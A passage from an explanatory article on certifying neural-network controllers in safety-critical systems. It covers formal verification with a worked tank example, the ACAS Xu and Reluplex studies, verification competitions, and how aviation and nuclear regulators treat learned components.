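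US federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually acts only when it suspects a defect. A robotaxi's safety claim therefore depends heavily on its service record, and other road users face the risk while the company collects it.

### How to prove something about a network

Formal verification can cover every input in a range, including those that were never tested. An engineer writes a property, such as "whenever the level is between 88% and 100%, the valve is at most 5% open". A program then either proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

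Most networks that engineers verify consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. A very small network for the tank could have two of them:

a = max(0, L − 80)

b = max(0, L − 90)

u = 20 − 2a + 2b

L is the level in percent and u is the valve opening in percent. The program first works out how far each unit can vary. For levels from 88 to 100, a lies between 8 and 20 and b between 0 and 10, so u can be at most

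20 − 2 × 8 + 2 × 10 = 24.

This is too high to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest a, which occurs at a level of 88%, with the highest b, which occurs at 100%. So the program splits the range at the point where b switches on:

- Below 90%, b is zero and a is at least 8, so u is at most 20 − 16 = 4.
- From 90% upwards, u = 20 − 2(L − 80) + 2(L − 90) = 0.

The valve is never more than 4% open in either case, which proves the property for every level in the range. This proof needed only one split, but a network with 300 such units could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore compute tighter bounds and eliminate large groups of cases together.

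### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tried these methods most often on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the horizontal part of the table takes more than 2 gigabytes even after heavy reduction, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

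In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University tested 45 of these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 hidden units. One property concerned an intruder almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying fast towards the drone. In that situation, the network must not give its best score to "clear of conflict", the advice that no manoeuvre is needed.

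Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applied. Of the ten properties in the study, it proved most, found inputs that violated others and timed out on one. Some properties took days to check. The counterexamples were as valuable as the proofs because each gave the developers a specific input for which to correct the network's behavior.

The property about the approaching intruder also shows how little a proof may cover. It does not apply at 1,900 feet. It rules out "clear of conflict" but would allow advice to turn towards the other aircraft. It also assumes that the inputs are right, so a network proven to satisfy it can still give bad advice if a sensor reports the intruder in the wrong place. Similarly, the tank's small network shuts the valve whenever the reading is 90% or more, but if the sensor reads ten points low, the valve is still 20% open when the true level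 is 90%.

However, a proof has one clear advantage over a service record when a controller is retrained. Engineers can run the same verification program on the new version in hours or days, whereas the count of failure-free years starts again.

### How large a network can be

The size of network that verification tools can handle depends on how wide a range of inputs the property covers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that gave final rankings to seven tools. The test problems still included ACAS Xu, along with VGG16, an image network with about 138 million parameters. For image networks, tools usually check whether tiny changes to one particular picture could change the answer, which covers a far smaller range of inputs than every situation in which two aircraft might meet.

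For a controller, a realistic aim today is to check a network with a few inputs and hundreds or perhaps thousands of units over its whole operating range. Kaulen and colleagues still call network verification an open problem. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for collision avoidance, which found that none was both scalable and certain to reach an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on another round of the competition, held in Lisbon in 2026.

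The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, which is sensible because lives may depend on the tools' results. Verification programs can themselves contain faults. Some also model the network with exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, so a property that holds only narrowly in the proof may fail in use.

Most of the competition's properties concern a single output of the network. A proof that the tank never overflows must also cover the tank's behaviour, because each command changes the next reading. CORA, one of the ranked tools, can analyse a controller together with a mathematical model of the system it controls. The proof then applies to the model, which can differ considerably from the real machine, as it did for the delivery robot that strayed more than 11 metres from its path.

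### Checking every entry in a table

Unlike most learned controllers, ACAS Xu has a complete specification, a table that gives the right advice for each listed situation. Engineers can therefore compare the network with the table entry by entry. For every entry the network gets wrong, they store the right answer in a short list that Christensen and colleagues call a Safety Net. The system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

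In the best designs for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the table's entries, and the list of corrections held the rest. Together, the networks and the list took up almost 1,000 times less space than the original table for horizontal advice, and more than ten times less for vertical advice. They agree with the table at every point it lists.

This method guarantees nothing about the network's output between the points. An earlier version divided a smaller part of the problem into 304,000 boxes and verified the network over each whole box, which covers the inputs between points. Neither version can correct errors in the table, so if the designers' calculation rated a dangerous manoeuvre as the best one, the network would recommend it.

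The approach also depends on having few inputs. Takami and colleagues' controller takes 24 readings. Dividing each reading into even two slices gives about 17 million boxes, and ten slices would give far too many to check. Nobody has a table of correct valve commands, either.

### What aviation regulators accept

Tests cannot establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour even for ordinary software, so aviation regulators rely on development assurance. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. A learned component does not fit this process because it has no code to trace back to requirements.

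EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents them as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act, intended to maintain the current level of safety. The rules cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts automatically under human oversight (Level 2). According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators, they exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn in service, and systems that combine different types of AI and have a high safety impact.

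EASA confirms in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework restricts criticality at first and does not permit "continuous or online learning during operations". Developers may retrain a model offline and install the new version through a controlled, documented process, but they must monitor it in service for worsening performance. These limits exclude the cases with the weakest evidence. One failure-free year of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each could show that a system meets the "major" limit, provided nobody changed the model during that year.

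Below the limit, EASA wants evidence about the learned part itself. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that developers must show that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from its training data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA's guidance also asks for evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. The guidance suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking each for enough data and stable behaviour. As with the 24 readings, this is difficult because the number of boxes multiplies with every new input.

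The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would rule out most of Level 2. Safety would also depend on how well a person supervises a machine that is nearly always right, which people do rather badly.

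The rules are not yet in force. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period on the proposal closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond in September. A further proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA can approve individual systems under special conditions, such as its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022).

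### Reinforcement learning and advanced automation

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds both Level 3, at which there may be nobody present to supervise, and reinforcement learning, the method behind the tank's controller. The draft is a concept paper, not a rule, and the agency took comments until 12 August.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes how EASA replaces the missing link between requirements and code. The developer declares the conditions the system can handle, and assessors ask whether each output occurred inside them. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims for uncertainty that is "bounded and managed", in the blog's phrase. At Level 3, a separate oversight system could take over the role of the watchful human, which resembles runtime assurance.

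The draft would also let developers meet requirements one level less strict if their system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good argument for this, because a warning system that misses one danger in ten still catches nine that crews might have missed. But the claim of a benefit is also statistical, and EASA would need service data to check it. The draft allows for "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights without acting on its conclusions. This is safe and produces realistic inputs, but it cannot show how a controller would respond to the consequences of its own commands.

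Industry standards are behind schedule. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working since 2019 on ED-324 (also called ARP6983), a joint guide to developing systems with machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the guide as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The guide's companion report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027, so developers of controllers like the tank's will wait longest.

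The FAA is proceeding case by case. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes between AI that has finished learning and AI that continues to learn, and favours gradual introduction, starting with low-risk uses. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, one panellist says the FAA wants industry to help it learn through successive approvals. Another argues that regulators should judge each feature by its behaviour and effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. That is fair where tests can cover the behaviour, but for rarer failures regulators have relied on how the software was built, so the presence of a neural network matters. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but different, which matters to manufacturers that need both approvals.

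### The first approved systems

The first approvals are for modest uses. In December 2025, Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI when it approved a runway overrun warning for an Embraer aircraft. The system tells pilots if the aircraft may be unable to stop on the remaining runway. Its neural networks have "frozen" parameters, and the system cannot operate the controls.

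In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois forecast that overrun warnings could become EASA's first AI application, followed by traffic detection. EASA later certified Embraer's overrun warning for the E2 family of jets in July 2026, according to Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026). That article mentions the company's algorithms but not neural networks, so the certified system may or may not be the AI application Dubois described.

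ANAC says Embraer chose the networks because they calculate quickly and need little memory. This suggests that the networks, like those in ACAS Xu, replace a slower calculation that engineers could already do. If so, Embraer could compare the networks with the original calculation as often as it liked.

A camera system has no such reference. Daedalean's PilotEye looks for other aircraft in video images, and its developers have to decide what variety of skies, backgrounds and aircraft is sufficient. AIN (2025) reported in June that the company was aiming for level C, which corresponds to "major" failures, had completed two of four audits and expected approval by the end of the year. In October, AOPA, the American pilots' association, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet received civil certification. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*,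 EASA's AI programme manager later spoke of possibly certifying a traffic detection system early in 2026.

### What nuclear regulators accept

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Because there was no nuclear standard for AI, they advised developers to build on existing safety engineering and to consider both how independently the AI would act and how serious its failure would be.

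Adelard's 2026 work for ONR is much more detailed, but it is advice to the regulator and not a rule. Adelard prefers to rest the safety claim on other components rather than on the AI or a monitor trained on the same data. ONR's existing limits on claims for computer-based systems apply regardless.

The statistics support this division of labour. Ten years without a failure are enough to support a claim of 0.3 failures a year, about the lowest rate ONR accepts for a control system without fuller justification. Engineers can test a trip 1,500 times on a test rig, but they would need 3,000 years without a failure to support a claim that a controller fails only once in 1,000 years.

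Practice in the nuclear industry is also cautious. The OECD trial that Nuclear News described was about AI for detecting anomalies, not for controlling plants. In the United States, the Diablo Canyon plant announced in 2024 that it would use generative AI to search its technical documents. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes levels of AI use that range from giving people information to full autonomy, but the NRC described these levels to prepare its staff, not to permit their use.

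An older American policy is more relevant to a learned safety system. In 1993, the NRC began requiring reactor designers to show that the plant could withstand a shared failure of its digital protection channels, usually by providing a different kind of backup. In 2023, it decided to let applicants use risk estimates to argue that a particular backup was unnecessary. That argument would be hard to make for identical copies of a trained network, because the risk estimate would need a failure probability that nobody can measure.

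### The tank under both sets of rules

EASA has no authority over tanks, but its November proposal can serve as a comparison. With an operator watching and able to override it, the learned controller would probably be a Level 2 system. The controller no longer learns, as the proposal requires. But 120magl describes the proposal as covering supervised and unsupervised learning, so a controller trained by reinforcement learning would not be covered until later rules. The limit on criticality would also exclude the controller if an overflow could kill many people and there were no independent trip.

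The owners could apply if the controller used supervised training and the hazard were less serious. They would have to define the operating domain, show that the training data represent it, and produce evidence that the controller behaves acceptably throughout it. After each retraining, they would have to show this again through the controlled change process.

A British nuclear site could let the same controller run the tank on much weaker evidence, as long as the trip was independent and could handle the worst command in the worst state. The owners would claim perhaps 0.3 dangerous commands a year for the controller and one failure in 1,000 demands for the trip. Retraining would still require new tests, but a bad update could invalidate the claim only if it raised the rate of dangerous commands above 0.3 a year or enabled the controller to defeat the trip. An aircraft that must keep flying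 has no safe state equivalent to a closed valve, so its regulators cannot make the same allowance for every learned controller.
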